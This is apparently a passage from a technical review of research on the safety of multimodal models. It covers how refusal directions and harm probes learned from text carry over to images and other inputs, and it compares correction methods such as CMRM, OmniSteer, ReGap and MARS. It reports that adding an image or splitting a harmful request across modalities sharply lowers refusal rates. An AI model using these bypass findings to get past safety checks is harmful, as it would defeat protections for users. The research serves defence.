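The caption alone provides most of the safety gain, but ShiftDC also keeps the image, so the model loses almost none of its ability to answer ordinary questions. In the other four models, including the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate over all 13 scenarios by 19 to 22 points. It worked best when applied from the middle layers onward and worst when applied from the first layer, possibly because the safety direction is poorly defined there.

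The evidence on false positives is more limited. Zou and colleagues asked each model whether harmless requests were harmful, and the correction changed the share of wrong answers by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points. But the requests came from ordinary benchmarks, and few of them sounded dangerous. The comparisons also include no matched random control, so attributing any effect to the direction itself would require a head-to-head test against one.

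When Zou and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to check the image carefully, activations moved towards "unsafe" for both harmful and harmless requests. This shift is in the opposite direction to the one images cause, and it would explain why such warning prompts also make models refuse harmless requests.

### Is it only an offset?

More recent work supports the idea that the text-derived boundary is still meaningful for images. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, in four open models, most unsafe image inputs fell on the safe side of a refusal boundary estimated from text. Moving activations to the unsafe side made the models refuse even harmless requests. They also checked for the explicitness problem by having GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the text and image versions of 972 requests. Both judged at least 97% of the unsafe pairs to have the same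 intent.

Other findings look more like shrinkage or rotation. In LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, one of the four models in *MMAligner*, *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found layers whose activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless text but show no such difference for harmful images. This may be compatible with the *MMAligner* result, because *Security Tensors* compares whole activations, and a small gap along one direction hardly affects their overall similarity. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that five linear directions can capture safety on text, but at least 50 are needed on images, across ten models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. A single text-derived direction would then miss much of what distinguishes harmful images, whatever threshold is used.

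The choice of layer also matters. Wu and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on image-text prompts with harmful text, then tested them on prompts where only the image was harmful. In LLaVA-OV, probes at layers 4 and 8 detected harmful text but not harmful images, while probes at layers 16 and 20 detected both. In Chameleon, probes at the later layers exceeded 90% accuracy when the text was harmful, but no layer's probe worked when only the image was. A probe that scores well on image-text prompts may therefore be detecting only harmful text.

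### What the probe is reading

Whether a request is harmful often depends on the image and the question together, so a good harm probe has to use both. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined whether common tests require this. They fitted their probes to activations from Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B on prompts with images, so the probes aren't text-derived, but the problems they found would affect any harm probe.

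In three of five public benchmarks, a classifier given only coarse colour statistics separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00. In the other two, VSCBench and MSSBench, colour statistics were little better than guessing, but probes on the averaged image tokens reached 0.88 to 0.90 on new images. These probes had no access to the question, because the image tokens come before it in these models. They may well recognise dangerous scenes, but their results can't show that the model connects the scene with the request, because the label in these benchmarks almost never depends on the request.

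Pairing each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful question stops a probe from relying on the image, but the probe can then rely on the question's wording. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94 with the real photographs and 0.96 when a plain grey rectangle replaced them. It still scored 0.98 with the grey rectangle after every pair containing an obviously dangerous word was removed.

Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four prompts. Each group pairs a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the picture and one to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. An image-only probe gives both requests about the hazardous scene the same score, so it can rank the unsafe prompt first at most half the time, and a text-only probe has the same limit. Probes with access to both image and text ranked the unsafe prompt first in 95.8% of groups for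 Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. Intermediate layers gave the best results, and SmolVLM2's accuracy fell to 55.6% at the last layer measured.

This is good evidence that the activations contain both facts, but the result doesn't require the model to combine them. A linear probe can add one point for a hazardous scene and another for a request to act, so the unsafe prompt, which has both, scores highest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by processing the image and the question separately and joining the two activations afterwards. Probes on the joined activations still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. The descriptive questions also came from a bank of only eight, so some of the success on the text side may depend on their wording.

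### Thresholds on a new dataset

Zhang and colleagues then set each probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on one benchmark and applied the probe unchanged to another. With thresholds set on VSCBench, the false-positive rate on MSSBench was 1.7% to 13.6%, depending on the model and layer. When the benchmarks were swapped, the rate rose to between 55.0% and 79.5%, meaning the probes flagged most of the harmless inputs in VSCBench.

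Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the false positive rate back to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This is almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured the rate on the same examples they had used to set the threshold. The probes also ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67, which changing the threshold can't improve. At 5% false positives, the transferred probes caught an average of only 6% to 14% of harmful inputs. Using the test labels to choose the threshold raised each end of that range by less than a percentage point. In the worked example, an AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, less than half the gap that remained after the rotation.

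Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%, but the upper figure is too optimistic because the training and test sets shared photographs. In MSSBench, 58.5% of the records reused an image from the training set. When Zhang and colleagues kept the photographs separate, probes caught 30% to 41%. Running the model a second time with a written safety policy and fitting a probe on that pass raised the rate to between 53% and 56% for Qwen3-VL-8B but lowered it for SmolVLM2. The second pass took 96 milliseconds on Qwen, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the ordinary probe.

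Thresholds can also fail without any images. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from text-only base models to later versions of the same models, in which the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The probes still ranked prompts well, which is consistent with the worked example, where a 35-degree rotation raises the error only from 2.3% to about 5%. (A cosine of 0.35 is a rotation of about 70 degrees.) But thresholds chosen on one text dataset didn't work on another, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. So a high false-positive rate on images is weak evidence of a modality shift unless the same probe also does well on unfamiliar text.

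### Detectors trained on more than text

Refitting the detector on images avoids the need to transfer it from text. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer of Molmo-7B by subtracting the average similarity between the activations of mismatched image-caption pairs from that of matched pairs. Layer 22 of 28 scored highest. The paper then trains a small neural network on that layer's activations, using about 3,000 harmful and 517 harmless image-question pairs, and reports 88.3% accuracy in detecting harmful image inputs. The image test sets consist mainly of harmful requests, so this figure gives little information about false positives. The layer-selection method may also be useful for a text-trained probe, because it needs captioned images but no harm labels.

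A different system of the same name shows how far safety training can generalise when the whole model takes part. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni as a guard model, which judges whether the inputs to another model are safe. To test generalisation, they left out one type of input during this training and compared the result with versions trained on it. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, changed as follows:

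| Type of input | Included in safety training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The average fell from 77.5 to 75.8. The published averages, 81.8 and 79.4, match the averages of the three rows other than audio. A loss of less than two points is encouraging, but the guard always trained on three of the four input types, and its base model could already process all four. The comparison also has no scores for the base model without safety training, so it isn't clear how much of the 76.8 on images came from training on the other inputs. None of the versions trained on text alone, which is the relevant case for a text-derived probe.

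### Testing a probe before using it

The evidence supports measuring a text-trained probe's ranking and threshold accuracy separately. Users should first compute the probe's AUROC on labelled image inputs, along with its false-positive rate and the share of harmful inputs it catches at the original threshold. Repeating these measurements on an unfamiliar text dataset shows how much of any drop comes from the images. The test should pair the same photograph with different questions and the same question with different photographs, and no photograph should appear in both the training and test sets.

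If the ranking holds up, recalibration requires no harmful images. It takes a few hundred harmless images that resemble what users will send, paired with the questions that normally accompany them. The new threshold is the score that 5% of these examples exceed. A separate set of harmless images should then be used to check the false-positive rate. With 300 calibration examples, chance alone can put the true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.2% to 6.7% when they calibrated on sets of about this size and tested within the same benchmark.

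If the probe doesn't reliably score harmful images above harmless ones, a new threshold only changes how many harmless inputs it flags, and the probe will still miss most of the harmful ones. The next step is to train a probe on images at the same layer. If the new probe does much better, the layer encodes the information but the text-derived direction misses it, and the options are to use the new probe or run the old one on captions. If the new probe also does badly, it makes sense to try later layers before concluding that the model doesn't represent the harm.

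## How the refusal signal changes when harmful content arrives through images

A model can represent a request as dangerous and still answer it, so a harm probe alone can't show whether the model will refuse. Researchers have therefore also measured how far a model's activations move towards refusal when the same request arrives as text, speech, images or video. This refusal signal can shift, shrink or change direction between formats, as probe scores can.

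### A blank image can be enough

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed early on that adding an image moves the activations away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. In one test, they paired 1,110 harmful questions with harmless pictures that weren't needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions without a picture and to 61.5% with one. With a blank image, the figure was still 56.9%, so the pictures' content explains little of the increase.

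Their correction, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), estimates the effect of having any image at all. It needs the activation $h_o$ for the real input, $h_t$ for the question alone, and $h_c$ for the question with a meaningless image. The corrected activation is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha(h_t - h_c).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the effect of the meaningless image and keeps whatever else the real picture contributed. A later formula in the paper subtracts $h_t - h_c$ instead, which would move the activation further from text, so anyone reproducing CMRM should check the sign. Applying CMRM to the last token at every layer reduced unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, while scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by about two points. A variant with one shared direction for the whole dataset reduced unsafe answers to 5.4%, which suggests that much of the shift is the same for all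 inputs.

The harm in these tests was in the text, though, so they show that a picture can disrupt the refusal of harmful text, which is a different problem from recognising harm in a picture. Newer models also seem less affected by an added image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested ten models on 472 harmful written requests, with and without a blank image. The effect of the image on refusal rates ranged from a 7-point fall to a 10-point rise. The test included only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the result may not hold for borderline requests.

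### Measuring the signal layer by layer

To follow the signal through the model, Wang and colleagues compute the text refusal direction $v_{\text{text}}$ at each layer from harmful and harmless requests. They then project the activation for a new input onto it, usually the activation at the final prompt token in work of this kind:

$$p(x) = \frac{(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmless text}})^{\top} v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert^2}.$$

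Here $\bar h_{\text{harmless text}}$ is the average activation on harmless text, so the average harmless text request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Plotting the score against layer shows where the signal builds or fades.

The comparison only works if the different versions of a request mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions and about 500 harmless ones and converted each into 11 forms. The image version is a picture of the written words, the video version shows the words on screen, and the audio version is synthetic speech. In the combined versions, an innocent-looking text request refers to another input that supplies the missing part, so the model has to combine them to find out what the user wants.

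Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about 97% of harmful requests that arrived in a single modality, but only about 75% of those that combined modalities. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about half of the combined requests. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 78.9% of requests that combined text with an image, 83.7% of those that combined text with audio and 74.2% of those that combined text with video.

The projections in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the same pattern. For requests in a single form, they stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. For requests that combined forms, they rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, dropped abruptly, and recovered only to about 0.7 in the late layers. Wang and colleagues call this "mid-layer dissolution".

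### How much of the gap is left

The figure of 0.7 is harder to interpret than it looks, because it measures distance from harmless text and so includes any offset. Computing a separate refusal vector $v_m$ for each form of input $m$ removes the offset. The gap along the text direction, as a fraction of the gap for text, is

$$\frac{v_m^{\top}v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert^2} = \cos(v_m, v_{\text{text}})\,\frac{\lVert v_m\rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert}.$$

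Wang and colleagues report the cosine and the ratio of lengths, and multiplying them gives the last column:

| Input | Cosine with text direction | Length relative to text | Gap along text direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.89 |
| Audio | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.98 |
| Video | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.76 |
| Combined inputs | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

For combined inputs, the last column gives outer limits: the product of the two lowest values and the product of the two highest. Between a third and three fifths of the gap remains. In the earlier worked example, where the text averages were 4 standard deviations apart, the error at the best threshold would rise from 2.3% to between 11% and 25%. This estimate assumes that the spread within each class stays the same, which can't be checked from averages alone.

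The table also helps explain the harmful average of 0.7. If the vectors and the late-layer projections describe the same layers, subtracting the gap of 0.33 to 0.62 from that average puts harmless combined requests at roughly 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0 for harmless text. Part of the 0.7 would then be an offset that harmless combined requests share, so the text direction would separate harmful from harmless requests less well than the 0.7 suggests.

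Most of the loss seems to come from shrinkage rather than rotation. The cosine is at least 0.73, so rotation alone would leave at least 73% of the gap, whereas the change in length alone could reduce it to 45%. Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to direction. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the formulas in their appendix add the variance of activation lengths to the variance of cosines, and the two have different units.

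### Adding an image or splitting the request

The combined versions both add another type of input and split the request into pieces. A model might miss the harmful meaning of a split request even if both pieces were text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this concern and reply that attackers will split requests in practice. Their reply justifies the test as a measure of security, but it doesn't show that mixing modalities causes the shrinkage.

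They suggest that future work put the complete request in every input. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tests something close to this by pairing a harmful written request with a picture of the same words. Compared with the written request alone, refusal ranged from 11 points lower to 4 points higher across the ten models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, refusal fell by about 20 points for split requests. The studies used different models and requests, but the comparison suggests that splitting causes much of that drop. Dividing the same requests between two passages of text would test this directly.

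### Reading words or recognising scenes

The cosine of 0.94 for images was measured on pictures that contain only written words. The model may read the words and then process them much like any other text, so the high cosine may not show that a text refusal direction works on a photograph of two bottles of cleaning fluid.

Wang and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw pictures from the harmful instructions, and compared the full activations for these pictures with those for the original text. The cosine similarity fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 between layers 15 and 27, while for the single-form versions it stayed above 0.85 through most of the model. They conclude that generated pictures lose too much of the original meaning, which is why they used written words. Lost meaning is probably part of the explanation, since a scene can show an object without showing what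 the user wants to do with it. The comparison therefore mixes lost meaning with a real difference in how the model represents scenes. It also covers whole activations, so it doesn't show whether the refusal component changed more or less than the rest.

Refusal rates show a similar difference. The researchers behind the neuron study paired images with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. All ten models refused more often when the image contained a written harmful request than when it showed a harmful scene:

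| Model | Harmful scene | Picture of a written request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Here too, the scenes may convey less of the request than the words do. Still, four of the ten models refused around 90% of the scenes, so some models can refuse without reading a harmful sentence. Nobody has measured the cosine similarity in these models between a text refusal direction and a direction computed from matched harmful and harmless scenes.

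Words in a picture can also cause unnecessary refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1% of harmless questions without an image, 24.8% when they came with an unrelated image of a harmful scene, and 54.5% when they came with an image containing the text of an unrelated harmful request. A text-derived direction that responds strongly to written words in images might therefore pick up the text in the image instead of the user's question.

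### Restoring the signal with OmniSteer

The refusal vectors for different forms of input still have a lot in common, so Wang and colleagues looked for a direction that they share. They place the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ side by side in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u^{\top}v_i)^2.$$

OmniSteer adds the shared direction at a few middle layers. At each of these layers, a small neural network sets the strength based on the current activation. It is trained to push harmful requests past a threshold along that direction and to keep harmless ones below a second threshold.

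OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2% across three models and a mix of text, audio, image and video tests. The average rose from 68% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 80% to 94% in Baichuan-Omni-1.5, and from 61% to 82% in MiniCPM-o-2.6. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, refusal of harmful requests that combined text and video rose from 35% to 98%, but refusal of those that also included audio fell from 58% to 55%. OmniSteer also lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's acceptance of harmless text requests from 85.7% to 77.2%, though the model's acceptance of harmless requests with images stayed at 98.5%.

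The text direction works nearly as well as the shared one. When Wang and colleagues used it instead in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, refusal fell from 85.3% to 82.5% on an image-and-text benchmark and from 99.9% to 98.9% on requests combining text, image and audio. Replacing the small networks with a fixed steering strength hurt performance more, cutting acceptance of harmless text requests from 77.2% to 48.2%. Choosing which requests to steer therefore matters much more than choosing the direction.

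That decision isn't text-derived, because the networks learned from text, speech, and text paired with images and video. They work rather like a harm detector trained on several modalities. But the text direction had some success without the networks. At a low fixed strength in the same model, it raised refusal of the combined requests from 78.9% to 91.9%, while acceptance of harmless requests fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. At five times that strength, the model refused nearly every harmful request but accepted only 38.8% of the harmless ones.

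### Drift away from text

CMRM treats the whole effect of an image as one shift. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into movement along a refusal direction and movement at right angles to it. The refusal direction $r$ is the average activation on harmful text requests that the model refused, minus the average on harmful text requests that it answered. The drift direction $g$ is the average change in activation from the text version of a request to its other versions, with the part along $r$ removed. That removed part is roughly what ShiftDC corrects. Each input then has two coordinates, its projections onto $r$ and $g$.

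Wang and colleagues' direction captures what kind of request the model received. The refusal direction here is computed only from harmful requests, so it captures whether the model refused them. It may also rest on few examples. If a model refuses 97% of 520 harmful instructions, only about 16 answered requests are left to average.

Guo and colleagues grouped harmful inputs with similar amounts of drift and used the silhouette coefficient to measure how well $r$ separated refused inputs from answered ones in each group. The coefficient compares each input's distance from its own class (refused or answered) with its distance from the other class. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the classes overlap. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, groups with larger drift had worse separation and more harmful answers. Guo and colleagues call this pattern "safety geometry collapse".

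The pattern alone is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers. Inputs of the same type have similar drift, and in the MiniCPM model drift was highest for image-only inputs. Sorting inputs by drift therefore largely sorts them by type, and a model could refuse image inputs less often for reasons other than drift.

Guo and colleagues then changed the drift directly by subtracting $\lambda g$ from the activations at every layer while the model processed the prompt. As $\lambda$ increased, the models generally answered a smaller share of harmful requests, although large values also damaged performance on ordinary tasks. Because $g$ is orthogonal to $r$, the subtraction can't raise the refusal score at the layer where it is applied. The score rose in later layers instead, and much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This makes it more plausible that drift plays a causal role.

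Normalisation could be part of the mechanism. Suppose the drift is as long as the rest of the activation and at right angles to it. Adding the drift then makes the activation 1.41 times as long, so normalisation at the next block shrinks the refusal gap to 71% of what it would otherwise have been. A drift that leaves the refusal score unchanged at one layer could therefore weaken the signal in later layers, and removing the drift would strengthen it again.

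### Choosing how much drift to remove

ReGap, the correction that Guo and colleagues built on this result, first subtracts a little drift as a trial and measures how much the refusal score rises in a later layer. If the rise exceeds a threshold, it applies a stronger correction, and otherwise a weaker one. These are the shares of harmful image requests that the models answered before and after ReGap:

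| Model | Omni-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% → 17.1% | 76.8% → 14.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% → 30.6% | 69.8% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% → 48.5% | 58.1% → 36.3% |

Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 0.8 points. The researchers calibrated ReGap on Omni-SafetyBench requests that they did not use for testing, so MM-SafetyBench is the more demanding test. MiniCPM-o-4.5 barely improved on MM-SafetyBench, so the correction for that model may depend on features of the calibration set. The trial subtraction also separated harmful from harmless inputs with 92% to 100% accuracy, but the two groups came from different datasets, so some of that accuracy may come from other differences between the datasets.

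One set of published settings doesn't fit the explanation that removing drift reduces harmful answers. For audio with text in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the stronger correction uses $\lambda = 0$ and the weaker one uses $\lambda = -0.1$. Neither value removes drift, and the negative one adds some. Yet the share of harmful audio-and-text requests that the model answered fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the settings contain an error or something other than removing drift caused the drop. Guo and colleagues also compared ReGap with other safety methods but not with subtracting a random direction of equal size. The stable benchmark scores make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that this particular direction was necessary.

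### Shared neurons

Similar directions don't prove that the model uses the same components to refuse text and images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched for individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer's computation) that contribute to refusal. It used a probe to find candidates that distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. It then set each candidate to its average value on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal. A neuron counted only if its effect was clearly larger than those of 300 control neurons. After silencing the confirmed neurons, the paper repeated the search twice to find others that had taken over their role.

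The procedure found 48 to 130 neurons per model with text, but at most nine with images and a neutral instruction. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal by an average of 43 percentage points for harmful written requests and 20 points for harmful scenes under the neutral instruction. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusal of these scenes fell from 93.4% to 60.7%. Neurons found with text alone therefore account for a substantial part of how these models refuse scenes. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high cosine similarity for pictures of words.

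Silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect on refusal for new scenes, with changes ranging from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise. The effects were often large on images like those used in the search. Silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 40 points on such images but had no effect on the separate test set. More than four fifths of the harmful images in the search came from one dataset, so these neurons may respond to its style or subjects.

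Some of the text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing them removed stock refusal phrases about eleven times as often as it changed the judge's verdict on whether the model had refused a written request. In other models, the two effects were similar in size. Counting phrases such as "I cannot" would therefore exaggerate the effect of silencing on refusal in some models.

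The same study's claim that text safety needs about five directions and image safety at least 50 has weaker support than the neuron result. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions at the best layer lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so the effect levels off early but almost all refusal remains. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points and removing 50 lowered it by 53, while removing the same numbers of random directions lowered it by 11 and 25. The image measurements also cover only four of the ten models. These results support the claim that the signal is more spread out for images, but they don't establish that five directions contain the signal for text.

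*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports moderate overlap between the safety neurons for text-dominated and image-dominated risks in a Qwen model, and partial transfer from one kind of risk to the other. These results are compatible with the 20-point effect on scenes, even though the search with images found few neurons of its own. Text-derived tools can probably influence how a model refuses harmful scenes, but they may miss whatever part of that behaviour remained when the text neurons were inactive.

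## Steering refusal on images with a direction learned from text

Harmful images are expensive to collect and upsetting to label, but lists of harmful written requests are easy to find, so it would be convenient to compute a refusal direction from text and use it to make a model refuse dangerous images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that this works in several open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, but only after correcting for the effect of images on the activations. They call the corrected method MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering).

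### The raw direction

D'Incà and colleagues ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions through each multimodal model. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and subtracted the average activations at the last template marker. Scaled to length one, the result is the refusal direction $\hat d$. The vector comes from the same model that later receives the images. The first version of the steering was

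$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h^{\top}\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Here the size of the change depends on the input. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula doubles the activation's component along the refusal direction. If that component is negative, the activation moves further from refusal.

The researchers asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption images from ViSU, a dataset of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, and steered one layer at a time. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to some extent. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL, 31 in Gemma and 19 in InternVL. But steering could also make the models refuse safe images. Gemma refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. A larger $\alpha$ made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more images of both kinds, but Gemma's safety was already getting worse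 at $\alpha = 2$.

### Why harmless pictures set it off

Without steering, these three models refuse at most 0.5% of the safe images, so the images alone don't cause the refusals. Steering causes them because safe images, like unsafe ones, have a large positive projection onto $\hat d$. Suppose a safe image projects to 20 and an unsafe one to 24. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula pushes the first by 20 and the second by 24, and the model may well refuse both.

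D'Incà and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average cosine similarity between safe images and $\hat d$ from the average for unsafe images. The difference was close to zero in Gemma and only slightly larger in the other two models. The images are offset along the refusal direction by much more than the gap between safe and unsafe images.

This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images move activations towards "safe" in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, but the two measurements use different baselines. Zou and colleagues compared an image with a caption of the same image, whereas a raw projection compares it with zero, which has no special meaning here. Harmless text could also have a positive projection at the same layer. MARS's tests don't include subtracting the text average instead of an image average, so it is unclear how much of the offset is specific to images.

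The direction of the shift may also depend on the model. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured refusal in unsteered models and found that attaching an image raised refusal in four hosted models but lowered it by 33 percentage points in Pixtral-12B. Attaching an image also raised refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model run in the same way as Pixtral. An offset measured in one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

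### MARS step by step

MARS first estimates the offset from images with no meaningful content. The researchers generated 128 images of random colours, averaged their activations at the chosen layer to get $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, and subtracted that average from each new activation:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}.$$

If the coloured images project to 21 on average, the safe image from before now projects to −1 and the unsafe one to 3. MARS acts only on positive values:

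$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_c^{\top}\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

For the safe image, $s$ is zero and the model runs as usual. For the unsafe one, MARS still has to choose a strength. It measures the distance $r$ from $h_c$ to the nearer of two points, the average activations for accepted and refused text (also centred), and sets

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{\lVert s\rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the distance is 5, then $\alpha = 5/3$ and the activation moves by $5/3 \times 3 = 5$ along $\hat d$. MARS adds this step at every position of the prompt, and during the answer only at the first generated token, which largely determines how the answer continues.

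The projection of 3 cancels out of the result. An image with a projection of 0.1 and the same distance would also move by 5, so the projection determines only whether MARS steers. The gate is therefore equivalent to a text-derived linear probe whose threshold is the average score of a coloured rectangle. This threshold is easy to set and requires no harmful images, but it depends on real harmless photographs scoring below the rectangles.

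D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius $r$ a trust region because activations inside it stay close to those the model produces for text. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a guarantee. If the nearest text average lies at right angles to the refusal direction, a step of 5 leaves the activation 7.1 away from that average. The distance also includes every difference between an image input and text, so an input that is unusual for harmless reasons is steered more strongly once the gate opens.

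### Choosing the layer without images

Steering every layer halved InternVL's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images, and left Gemma and Molmo2 refusing less than 1% of unsafe pictures. MARS therefore picks a single layer to steer, using a second set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless written prompts.

MARS gives each layer three scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and a direction computed from the new prompts. It checks whether the direction generalises, because *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that steering vectors do so unreliably. The second is how accurately the new prompts can be sorted by whether they lie nearer to accepted or refused text. The third is how far the harmless prompts lie on the accepted side of the midpoint. MARS rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, adds the three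 together and picks the layer with the highest total. It picked layer 23 in Qwen3-VL, 26 in Gemma and 25 in InternVL. In each model, raw steering had produced the most refusals of unsafe images at a different layer.

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Without the sorting score, the procedure selects another layer in Molmo2, and refusal of unsafe images drops from 68.1% to 12.3%. But the text scores don't always find the best layer. In InternVL, the procedure selects a different layer if the first score is left out, and the model then refuses 96.3% of unsafe and 21.5% of safe images, compared with 70.4% and 10.3% at the layer MARS uses. Some developers would prefer the layer with more refusals, but without labelled images they wouldn't know about it.

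### Results on five models

The table shows percentages before and after MARS. The first two results columns give refusal rates on ViSU, the MMMU column gives accuracy on ordinary questions with images, and the video column gives refusal rates on Video-SafetyBench.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU | Harmful video requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 | not tested |
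| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

The image results are strong for a method that uses no harmful images. However, they concern captioning, and refusing to describe a violent photograph isn't always the right response, since a content moderator or a blind user may have a good reason to ask. For the photograph of the cleaning fluids, the model needs to distinguish a worried user's question from a malicious one. ViSU doesn't test this because it keeps the request constant.

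Two other benchmarks are closer to requests for help. HADES uses harmful images that contain written cues. Recent models mostly refused its original prompts, so D'Incà and colleagues replaced them with a neutral instruction to list how to perform the activity shown. Refusal then fell to between 17% and 65%, and MARS raised it to between 59% and 99.5%. (For Molmo2, the paper gives both 95.8% and 92.0%.) On MM-SafetyBench, MARS raised refusal by about 30 to 42 percentage points in four models, but only from 23.7% to 32.5% in Gemma. Neither benchmark has harmless counterparts, and the written cues make the HADES images easier for a text-derived direction to handle than plain scenes.

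Qwen3.5 is the clear failure on utility. Its accuracy fell by 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on MMMU-Pro, though the paper describes the effect as modest over-refusal. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on at least an eighth of the MMMU questions. Yet the same model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, so a low refusal rate on easy captions doesn't guarantee that MARS won't affect answers to other harmless inputs. Removing the centring or the gate barely changed the drop in accuracy. The layer or the step size is a more likely cause, though the threshold could still be wrong for long exam questions.

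MARS also had some success with a model that refuses relatively little. LLaVA-1.5 13B refuses only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions even when they are given as text, so its refusal direction is based on 33 examples. Steering with this direction raised refusal from almost zero by 28 points on ViSU and 32 points on HADES. D'Incà and colleagues still list the need for an existing refusal direction as a limitation of the method. They also acknowledge that subtracting an average may not remove all of the effect of images, and that some over-refusal remains.

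### What the centring contributes

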